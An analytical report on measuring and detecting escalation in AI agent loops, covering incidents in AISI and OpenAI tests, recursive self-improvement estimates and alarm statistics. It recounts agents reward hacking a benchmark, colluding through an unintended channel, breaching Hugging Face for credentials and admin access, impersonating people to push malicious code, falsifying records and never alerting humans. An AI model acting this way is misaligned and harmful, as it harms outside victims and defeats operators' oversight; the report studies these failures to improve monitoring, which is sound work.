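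The nine-day exchange used about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 7,000 a day, which is so little for an agent that an alarm based on token use would probably have missed it. In that time, the two agents designed a protocol to coordinate with each other, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. The number of processes without an end date would have been a better signal than token use.

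The agents' storage could grow in the same way. Two other agents agreed to remember all their conversations with a researcher who wasn't their owner, and kept a file on her that grew with every message. When she sent about ten emails with attachments of 10 megabytes each, the mail server stopped working. The agents had not told their owner about the growing storage use.

These cases are weak evidence that agents seek resources for themselves. Shapira and colleagues expected the agents to use their scheduling tools to pursue longer goals, but the agents rarely did and usually asked a person for detailed instructions. The scheduling tools were also faulty for part of the study. The processes seem to have come from agents following a request literally and never asking when it should end. The study can't show how often this happens because it was designed to find failures. One earlier "infinite"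 conversation also turned out to have a person prompting the agents every few messages.

Many healthy agents also start permanent processes, since an owner may want a service that watches a file. The difference is whether the owner approved the process and knows how to stop it. An operator could require every background process to carry an expiry date and the name of the person who approved it, and could shut down any process missing either one.

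### Nineteen actions on the open internet

Gaining reach or resources is more serious when it involves outsiders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had such a case in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on one of two simulated networks. In ten of these runs, an agent went beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

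Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

The test conditions made this easier. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution, so the mistake can't fully explain them. AISI says it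 is still unclear when the agents understood that their targets were real.

These agents seem to have gained reach without succeeding at their task. A reader's comment on security expert Bruce Schneier's post *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) summarises AISI's technical report. According to the comment, Mythos 5 didn't solve the challenge in any run that involved unsanctioned actions, for reasons that included alert people, platform defences and agents running out of tokens.

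Some of what the agents acquired also remained available after the run ended. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. A ledger that starts from zero with every run would therefore miss part of the growth. This reuse also means the ten runs weren't independent, so nine in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this from a fresh start.

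The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but nothing had been monitoring the agents' actions in real time.

### From a broken benchmark to Hugging Face

The largest known case happened inside OpenAI earlier that month. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs it from the agents' messages and reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

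From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task names a program and one flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it broke in. But by the report's estimate, 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into through the named flaw, so many agents had a task with no valid solution.

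OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents shared a store of software packages, and some found they could leave messages for one another there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

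In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents took less than four hours to find a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, which OpenAI's version did not do.

The agents therefore spent the following days trying to get past an obstacle that didn't exist. They split into projects to learn how the scorer worked, to change the programs they had to attack and to make the cheat look legitimate. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with it.

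| Date | What the agents gained |
|---|---|
| 8 July | A way to communicate, which OpenAI had not intended |
| 9 July | Use of an outside customer's rented cloud machine, with easier internet access |
| 10 July | Working credentials for Hugging Face accounts |
| 11 July | Private data, then the ability to run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Access to more of Hugging Face's systems, including private databases and code |
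| 13 July | Administrator access to OpenAI's own package store |

Over the same period, the agents found no general way to get past the scorer they imagined. Around 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, many of them stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think an outside process probably ended these runs, so most of those agents may never have submitted an answer. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

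Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data. The investigators' later analysis suggests that answers were a secondary aim. They used a model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as interested more generally in shared infrastructure or credentials. An agent could have more than one label, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

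Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help others. Agents with little budget left took part in experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results would be useful to the group. One agent with a very large budget agreed to end its run early after others pressured it. An operator looking at these runs one by one would have seen failures and early exits, while the group was gaining information.

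### How the incident would read on each signal

Nobody calculated the earlier sections' measurements during the incident, so the readings in this table are inferences from what the investigators describe.

| Signal | Relevant evidence | Probable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity and novelty | New projects, message formats and rules for working together kept appearing | Healthy |
| Perplexity and entropy on fixed texts | The agents were running a test, so their weights should have stayed the same | No change |
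| Repeated actions | The main coordinator complained of duplicated work, but by different agents | Few alarms in any single log |
| The agents' own reports | Many announced breakthroughs, and some of these were real gains in access | Rapid progress |
| Benchmark score | The general cheat would have earned full marks | Success, if agents submitted it |
| Task validity | The cheat didn't use the required flaw | Failure |
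| Spending within the grant | OpenAI had assigned each agent a budget | Expensive but permitted |
| Acquisition beyond the grant | An unapproved channel, then credentials and machines | Alarm from the first evening |

Task validity means that the agent obtained the result in the way the task required. It is the only measure of task performance in the table that clearly shows failure, but the record of what the agents acquired shows that their reach grew anyway.

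The table also shows that hidden tests can miss cheating. A hidden test that checked only the flag would have accepted the cheat, so visible and hidden scores would have agreed. To catch it, the operator would have needed to check how the agent got the flag. The agents wrongly assumed OpenAI was doing something close to this.

The number of messages is a poor measure of what the agents achieved. About 9 percent of the messages and files that the investigators could classify reported a result, based on the labels that agents put on their messages. The rest were mostly ideas, answers and questions. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Some of it clearly failed. One agent confidently predicted when a wave of system resets would come, and others soon showed it was wrong. Another proposed a risky action, gave the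 group about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody did.

Results per dollar can't be calculated for the incident because OpenAI removed the agents' budgets from the published report. Even with the budgets, the benchmark score would be the wrong measure of results. If a thousand agents had each submitted the cheat on an impossible task, the ledger would have listed a thousand cheap successes, even though none of the results were valid.

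Signs of growing reach appeared before the attack. On 26 June, an agent gained administrator access to the package store, where agents were already exchanging messages. On 4 July, their heavy use of the store caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July and restarted its experiments the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's own account, reports that the company missed several such warnings and failed to act on them.

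OpenAI also didn't know at first that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials the agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, the software developer Simon Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). A ledger based only on what the operator knew would have been incomplete, because the victim knew about the access first.

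### Limits of the investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They agreed with the company to answer seven questions about how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated, mostly between 7 and 13 July. They didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, and that was also outside their scope.

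The investigators' access was unusually good but depended on OpenAI. They read about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the models' reasoning, but couldn't question the unreleased model that accounted for roughly 95 percent of the activity. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and limited how much of the agents' reasoning the report could quote word for word. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future.

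Many of the records also ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. The same model had carried out about 5 percent of the activity under investigation. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

The investigators also had incomplete records, which covered about 30 percent of the agents' message board activity at their second visit and a little over 90 percent in the final set. Agents had falsified small parts of at least 7 percent of the records, and the investigators couldn't rule out other falsifications that were harder to spot.

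These problems affect some findings more than others. The message count comes directly from the stored data, and the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their collection. The figure of 700 attackers and the findings about the agents' motives are less certain because they depend on a model's classifications.

### Serious escalation or reward hacking?

There is a good case that the incident was reward hacking that became a break-in because isolation was weak. Nearly every agent whose goals the investigators examined was looking for something that could help it pass its test. Many of the tests were impossible, and the shared package store connected agents that should have been separate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims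 that the protections on the company's public products would have detected the attack.

The agents' limited efforts to deceive people also fit this view. They often tried to get around automatic checks but rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be manipulation, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that had coordinated much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the attack produced nothing useful for its task.

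Weak isolation explains how the agents could attack Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain why so many of them did. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90 percent joined in. They often noted that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human, and none did. Many agents also worked to give the whole group more general abilities, with no clear benefit to their own scores.

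OpenAI's replacement of the package store gives only limited evidence about what better isolation would achieve, because the new store still connected the agents. The first agents in the investigators' collection started at about 9 p.m. on 7 July, with every earlier message gone, and agents were communicating again by 5 p.m. the next day. Deleting the old messages hadn't removed the behaviour, but real isolation might have kept each agent's cheating within its own container.

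Some of AISI's agents went beyond their scope even when the intended solution was available, which weakens the argument that impossible tasks were to blame. The results don't settle the question of isolation, because AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose.

The two descriptions are compatible because reward hacking describes what most of the agents were trying to do, while escalation describes what happened to their reach. Escalation, as defined here, doesn't require a desire for power or even a goal beyond the test, so the incident clearly qualifies. OpenAI seems to accept both parts of the explanation. According to CyberScoop's article *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack.

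This loop can't be called self-sustaining, because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers and budgets, and activity on the message board fell sharply after many of their runs ended. But after 13 July, a later group of agents found the message board and adopted a method the first group had developed for proving who had sent a message.

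## How soon could compounding growth be told from a plateau?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained new access every day from 8 to 13 July 2026, until Hugging Face locked them out. A chart of their access drawn on 11 July would not have shown how soon those gains would end.

Improvement is steady if each cycle adds about the same amount, and it compounds if each gain makes the next one take less work or less time. An agent whose score rises by five points every week is improving steadily. If the first five points take a week, the next five take five days and the five after that take three days, its gains are compounding. Compounding growth can still level off when the loop runs out of something it needs, such as computing power or easy problems.

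### Ten steps are too few

Suppose two loops start at 1 and grow at a rate of 0.2 per step. The first grows exponentially, without limit. The second follows a logistic curve, which grows almost as fast at first but slows as it approaches a ceiling, here 100:

exponential: x = e^(0.2t)

logistic: x = 100 ÷ (1 + 99e^(−0.2t))

The table adds a third loop that gains 0.64 at every step.

| Step | Steady | Exponential | Logistic |
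|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.72 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 7.39 | 6.95 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 54.6 | 35.5 |
| 30 | 20.2 | 403 | 80.3 |

After ten steps, the exponential loop is only about 6 percent ahead of the logistic one. If readings are typically off by 10 percent (one standard deviation), a reading of 7.2 fits both curves. An operator who chose the nearer curve from that step's reading alone would be wrong about 38 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Using all ten readings would lower the error rate only to about 31 percent. At step 20, a single reading would lead to the wrong choice only about 2 percent of the time.

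The choice is harder in practice because nobody knows the curves in advance. An exponential with a rate of 0.194 instead of 0.2 also reaches 6.95 at step 10, so at that step it looks just like a loop that is about to level off.

The distance to the ceiling determines how long the ambiguity lasts:

exponential ÷ logistic = 1 + (exponential − 1) ÷ ceiling

With a ceiling of 1,000, the compounding and logistic curves would differ by only about 5 percent at step 20. With the ceiling of 100, the error rate for a single reading first drops below 5 percent at step 19, when the logistic loop has reached 31. The evidence for a plateau therefore comes after much of the growth has happened. Compounding is easier to tell from steady improvement, because those curves differ clearly by step 5.

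The logistic loop shows almost no flattening at step 10, when its growth rate has fallen only from 0.198 to 0.186 per step. This weakens any forecast based on the lack of a visible bend. The Decoder reports one such forecast from Anthropic, which considers its AI progress unlikely to stall because no flattening is visible so far.

### How much activity does one task trigger?

Some loops grow by spreading, as when one agent's message prompts other agents to act. Their growth depends on the branching ratio R, the average number of further messages or tasks that each one triggers. If R is below 1, the activity dies out, and one starting event leads to a total of

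1 + R + R² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

events, counting itself. With R = 0.9, the total is 10. With R = 1.1, each round has 10 percent more activity than the last, and after 20 rounds the activity per round is about 6.7 times what it was at the start.

An operator needs a fairly large sample to tell these two values apart. If triggered messages arrive independently and at random, an estimate of R from 100 messages has a standard error of about 0.1, so a measured value of 1.0 would be compatible with both 0.9 and 1.1. Real messages are less regular than this. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent sent hundreds of assignments, and a few such senders can dominate the average.

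R also measures growth per round, not per day. With R = 1.1, those 20 rounds take 20 minutes if agents answer in a minute, but 20 weeks if each round is a week-long experiment. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that speed up AI research, calls the length of a round the "generation time" and describes it as a neglected parameter.

A high R doesn't mean that agents are becoming more capable. Two agents that always answer each other have an R of 1, even if they only exchange compliments. If three agents each reply to every message from the others, each message triggers two more, so R is 2 and the tenth round contains 1,024 messages for each initial message. An alarm based on R could catch a runaway conversation early, but an operator would have to check what the messages achieved to know whether the agents were becoming more capable.

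### Did AIDE²'s improvements speed up?

A more direct test of compounding is whether an improved agent finds the next improvement sooner. In the eight-day run of AIDE², the loop accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The steps used roughly the same resources, so if each rewrite had made the next one easier to find, the gaps should have shrunk, but they showed no consistent decline.

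After the first two accepted rewrites, the gaps between acceptances were 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 steps, and the run ended after 14 more steps without another. At step 47, the first three of these gaps looked like acceleration, but the next two were longer.

These gaps don't show a plateau either, since each accepted rewrite had to beat a higher grade than the one before. Fairly even gaps fit steady improvement best, though seven events are too few to rule out mild compounding or a gradual slowdown.

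The main run also lacked the most important route to compounding, because the same human-engineered research agent proposed the rewrites throughout. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate "ignition test" of six 50-step runs, all starting from the improved agent accepted at step 47. In three runs, a copy of that agent also proposed the rewrites, while in the other three the human-engineered agent did.

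The average final grade was 0.780 in runs led by the improved agent and 0.782 in runs led by the human-engineered one. The improved agent's runs reached their final level after about 20 steps on average, compared with about 40 for the others. If that difference is real, the loop had produced an improver that worked twice as fast. But Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive, because there were only three runs of each kind and one lucky grade can shift a run's timing considerably.

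The original run ended at almost the same grade, 0.778, so another possibility is that a better harness can improve the same model's results on these tasks only up to a limit. In that case, a better improver would reach the limit sooner but go no higher. The agents' gains on outside benchmarks show that the loop improved them, but not that it was improving them faster over time.

### When feedback becomes self-sustaining

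The same question arises for whole laboratories that use AI to develop AI, a process often called recursive self-improvement (RSI). A July note from METR (2026) points out that people use this term very differently. Some mean any feedback from a model's abilities to the development of better models. Others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for development without humans. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the last meaning, an AI system that can design and develop its own successor autonomously, and says the company isn't there yet. According to The Random Archivist's *2027*, a personal blog, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Google was starting to get onto the "RSI treadmill". He was describing researchers and models working together, which fits only the loosest definition.

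Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who wrote METR's note, avoid the term in their own work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), they and seven other economists instead ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Their model starts from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a lab needs half as much computing power to train an equally capable AI model. Greater efficiency makes AI models more capable, and more capable models help find the next gains in efficiency. But those gains may become harder to find. The outcome depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in the speed of discovery for each 1 percent rise in efficiency. The table shows what happens when efficiency doubles and outside inputs stay the same.

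| Elasticity | Efficiency gained per month | Percentage growth rate | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.74 times as much | 0.87 times as high | Longer |
| 1.0 | 2 times as much | Unchanged | The same |
| 1.2 | 2.30 times as much | 1.15 times as high | Shorter |

An elasticity of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, like a savings account with a fixed interest rate. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a value above 1, as if the interest rate rose with the balance.

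To estimate whether AI research meets this condition, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three factors:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

They set the first factor at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). This third factor is about 6.5, meaning that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 index points. The second factor must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional index point has to increase research effort by at least 15 percent.

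The actual figure seems to have been lower, at about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and Claude's score has risen by 16 points since early 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence of any speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, though the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

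Small changes to the inputs can reverse this conclusion. The 9 percent is an average. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the figure for those points would be about 17 percent, which is above the threshold. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that estimate, and research effort still tripling, the same formula would give a threshold of about 7 percent, which is below even the average.

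Other errors point the opposite way. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a faster engineer doesn't speed up research by the same factor if experiments still have to wait for computers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that well-calibrated answers are hard to get from such surveys. The engineers rated Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure the rise to a different model, Opus 4.8. METR's note calls the calibration very loose and says a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out.

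Even real acceleration may be brief. Suppose training requires two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If each uses 50 units of compute and AI cuts one to a tenth of that, the total falls from 100 to 55. Another tenfold improvement lowers it only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and while it lasts, it could look just like the start of sustained acceleration.

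### Anthropic's measurements

A lab could also track how much of its research is done by AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates tasks on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the levels run from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, but none of the measured work was at AL5.

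Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. The ratings therefore depend on a model's judgement of work by closely related models. Having people rate a random sample of the tasks would show how far to trust the model's ratings.

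Even if the ratings are accurate, the index measures AI's participation in research, not the speed of research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that more AI participation doesn't demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take up 26 percent of research time. If they now took no time and nothing else changed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other work. The index also can't exceed 100 percent, so its growth must eventually slow even if research keeps accelerating.

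Anthropic's other criterion, a sustained twofold acceleration, is more relevant to this question. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, but that the company didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

A doubling in the speed of progress would be important, but it wouldn't prove compounding, because progress could then continue steadily at the new speed. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, compounding requires the speed to keep rising while outside inputs stay fixed.

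### Naam's objection and the newer evidence

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated in September that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later post on Noahpinion, the blog that published his essay, summarises his reasons: AI can automate only short stretches of research, each gain in capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, further progress needs exponentially more computing power and money, and the overall pace shows no sign of accelerating.

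Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a smaller shortfall. They put the gain at 9 percent per point when 15 is necessary, so the loop would have to be a little less than twice as strong. Most of the difference could come from how much AI speeds up research. In their formula, a loop five to ten times too weak corresponds to research becoming about 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast over those 16 index points, instead of four times. If the speed-up was less than twofold, as Anthropic stated, the loop would be at least 3.6 times too weak. That is closer to Naam's estimate than to the one based on the engineers' survey, although Naam used his own model.

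His point about the missing acceleration is weaker, for the same reason as Anthropic's point about the missing plateau. The early part of an accelerating curve can look much like the old trend. Acceleration can also have causes other than AI agents. Todd notes that Epoch believes a faster trend began in early 2024, about a year before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, so AI agents probably didn't start it.

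Evidence since then more strongly supports an acceleration, but outsiders can't easily check it. Noahpinion's post, from November, quotes a new METR report based partly on unpublished Anthropic data. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. The report measures progress on Anthropic's internal capability index, not the public one. The post also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that progress has sped up but each unit of it costs more. A lab can move faster by spending more, but progress that depends on rising spending isn't self-sustaining in Cunningham and colleagues' sense.

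Also in November, Woodhouse wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic had acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. He concluded that the company had largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. That conclusion doesn't fit the definition in *When AI builds itself*, which requires an AI that can build its successor autonomously.

The baseline has also changed. In August, Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, while Woodhouse's figure compares it with an earlier period, when the company also had fewer staff and less computing power. Suppose the pace has doubled since then and, as METR guesses, AI caused 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have risen to 1.2 times its old level. Research would then be about 1.7 times (2 ÷ 1.2) as fast as without AI, still short of the August criterion.

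If the old trend was stable, a lasting doubling in the pace of progress should become visible within months. Suppose a capability index normally rises by one point a month, and a new model's score is typically off by two points. Two months after the pace doubles, a new model would score two points above the old trend, which could easily be noise. After four months, the gap would be four points, twice the typical error. It would take longer to learn whether the pace had settled at its new level or was still rising. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, warns that extreme scenarios may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

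A lab could measure the strength of the feedback directly, without waiting for the curve to bend. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much researchers' productivity rises with additional capability. A lab could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same computing budget, and compare the verified progress each group makes. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the gain per index point was approaching 15 percent. The ignition test did something similar for AIDE², but a lab would need many more than three runs on each side.

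## How often would these signals miss or raise false alarms?

An operator who uses a signal to stop a loop or alert a person has to choose a threshold. Any threshold will miss some loops that are about to escalate and flag some healthy ones. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often loops escalate.

### When escalation is rare

A window counts as dangerous if it comes shortly before an escalation, and the base rate is the share of all windows that are dangerous. The base rate, a detector's sensitivity (the share of dangerous windows in which it fires) and its false alarm rate together determine its precision, which is the share of its alarms that are right.

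Suppose 1 percent of windows precede an escalation, and a detector has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. In 10,000 windows, it would give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an escalation | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Healthy | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Of the 575 alarms, 80 are right, or about 14 percent. The detector can still be useful, because an alarm raises the probability of escalation from 1 to 14 percent. That is a good reason to read the log, but probably not to discard a week of work. A much larger share of alarms are right when the danger is more common. In AISI's cybersecurity test, agents acted outside the simulation in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. If the same share of windows were dangerous, 58 percent of the detector's alarms would be right.

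False alarms also accumulate. If each healthy window has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 independent windows is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. In practice, alarms tend to cluster, which lowers this chance a little. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector of agents that leak information, with a nominal false alarm rate of 5 percent per call. If the alarms had been independent, they would have affected about 69 percent of episodes, but they affected 59 percent.

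An operator therefore has to decide whether a 5 percent false-alarm limit applies to a single check or a whole run. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) also distinguishes a limit on the chance of a false alarm by a set time from a limit over the entire stream of data.

Tests of agent monitors can make precision look much better than it would be in use. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that caught 63 percent of failing runs at a false alarm rate of 10 percent. Its precision was between 97 and 99 percent, but 87 percent of the test runs had failed. Precision would drop to 25 percent if 5 percent of runs failed, and to 6 percent if 1 percent failed.

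Precision also depends on what the healthy runs look like. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector had an AUROC of 0.88, yet with 2 percent of runs under attack it would raise 12 false alarms for every correct one. Its precision was 11.7 percent when the other runs were ordinary and 3.9 percent when they were harmless but hard to tell from attacks. A loop that opens new accounts with its owner's permission would be a similarly hard case for an escalation detector.

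A strict limit on false alarms can also keep a detector from raising any alarms. *PrefixGuard* (2026) set a 10 percent limit for detectors that warn of failure while an agent is still working. In 25 of 48 detector runs, no test case triggered an alarm. The best results came from the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, where one setting caught 84 percent of failures with 8.8 percent false alarms. On TerminalBench, detectors never caught more than 31 percent of failures, so a good result on one kind of task doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

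### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists use a general theory of early warning called critical slowing down. A stable system soon returns to normal after a small disturbance, but near some tipping points the force that pulls it back weakens. Suppose a system keeps a fraction φ of its displacement from one reading to the next and then receives a random shock with a variance of 1. The variance of its readings is 1 ÷ (1 − φ²), and the correlation between consecutive readings (the lag-1 autocorrelation) is φ.

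| φ (autocorrelation) | Readings until half a disturbance has gone | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

Rising variance and autocorrelation could therefore warn of a tipping point even if nobody knows what is driving the system towards it. But much of the rise comes late. For a common type of tipping point, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, give the approximate variance as

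variance = σ² ÷ (4 × √distance)

where σ is the strength of the noise and the distance is how far the system still is from tipping. The variance doubles only after the system has covered three quarters of the distance.

The theory assumes that random disturbances change much faster than the system recovers, and that the pressure on the system changes much more slowly. The measured quantity must also reflect the part of the system that is weakening. Suppose that part contributes a variance of 1 to a reading and unrelated noise contributes 10. If the 1 doubles, the total rises only from 11 to 12. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that a missing signal doesn't rule out an approaching transition.

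Warnings can be unreliable even when these conditions hold. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) reports a simulation in which a variance detector set to catch 90 percent of transitions had a false alarm rate of 49 percent. The paper describes this as a best case.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on honeybee colonies. Its mathematical models predicted that a colony would slow down before it collapsed. But in simulations, one year of data produced no lasting, statistically significant warning. With 27 years of data, a warning took about 1,600 days to appear.

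The researchers also had temperature records from ten real hives, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. In the daily averages, variance had an AUROC of 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48, both worse than guessing (0.5). In readings taken every 20 minutes, variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. A fall in average temperature did best, scoring 0.57 on the daily averages and 0.66 on the 20-minute readings. Ten hives are too few to rank the signals, but the results give no reason to prefer variance or autocorrelation to a direct measure of the colony's condition.

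### Sudden discoveries and changes of access

Proverbio and colleagues note that the theory doesn't predict a warning before sudden shocks or rapid changes in conditions. An agent's reach often changes suddenly. If it finds a working password in a file, it gains access in one step, and its earlier behaviour need not have become slower or more variable. The same applies when an operator gives a loop a new model or opens its internet connection. A steadily improving loop also has no fixed normal state to return to, so its variance may rise just because its scores are trending upward.

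Spreading activity is a better candidate. When the branching ratio R is below 1, each round of a burst has R times as many messages as the round before. R then corresponds to φ, and bursts would last longer as R approached 1. If R rose slowly, these longer bursts could warn of a runaway exchange between agents, but this remains a theoretical possibility.

Collapse can also be abrupt. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) reports that agents in three simulated environments suddenly went from working reliably to failing as they had more to keep track of. It predicts that an agent loses track of the state of its task before it takes its first invalid action. If so, asking the agent about that state could give an earlier warning than watching for invalid actions.

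*Entropy Collapse* (2025) goes further and argues that feedback systems of this kind collapse suddenly, with no warning from entropy. Zhang's *Silent Collapse* is evidence against such a general claim, because it found that entropy fell before collapse was visible. However, entropy also fell below the alarm threshold in a loop that recovered.

### Mullett's benchmark

In *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, the independent researcher David Mullett accepted a collapse detector only if it raised false alarms in 3 to 7 percent of healthy cases. Mullett set this range before comparing the detectors.

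His own detector combines three signals: disturbances grow, the system's recent output increasingly determines what it does next, and diversity falls. It fires when all three are beyond the 95th or 5th percentile of healthy cases for three windows in a row. The competing detectors included variance, autocorrelation, permutation entropy (which measures how varied the ups and downs in a series are) and matrix profile (which compares each stretch of a series with the others).

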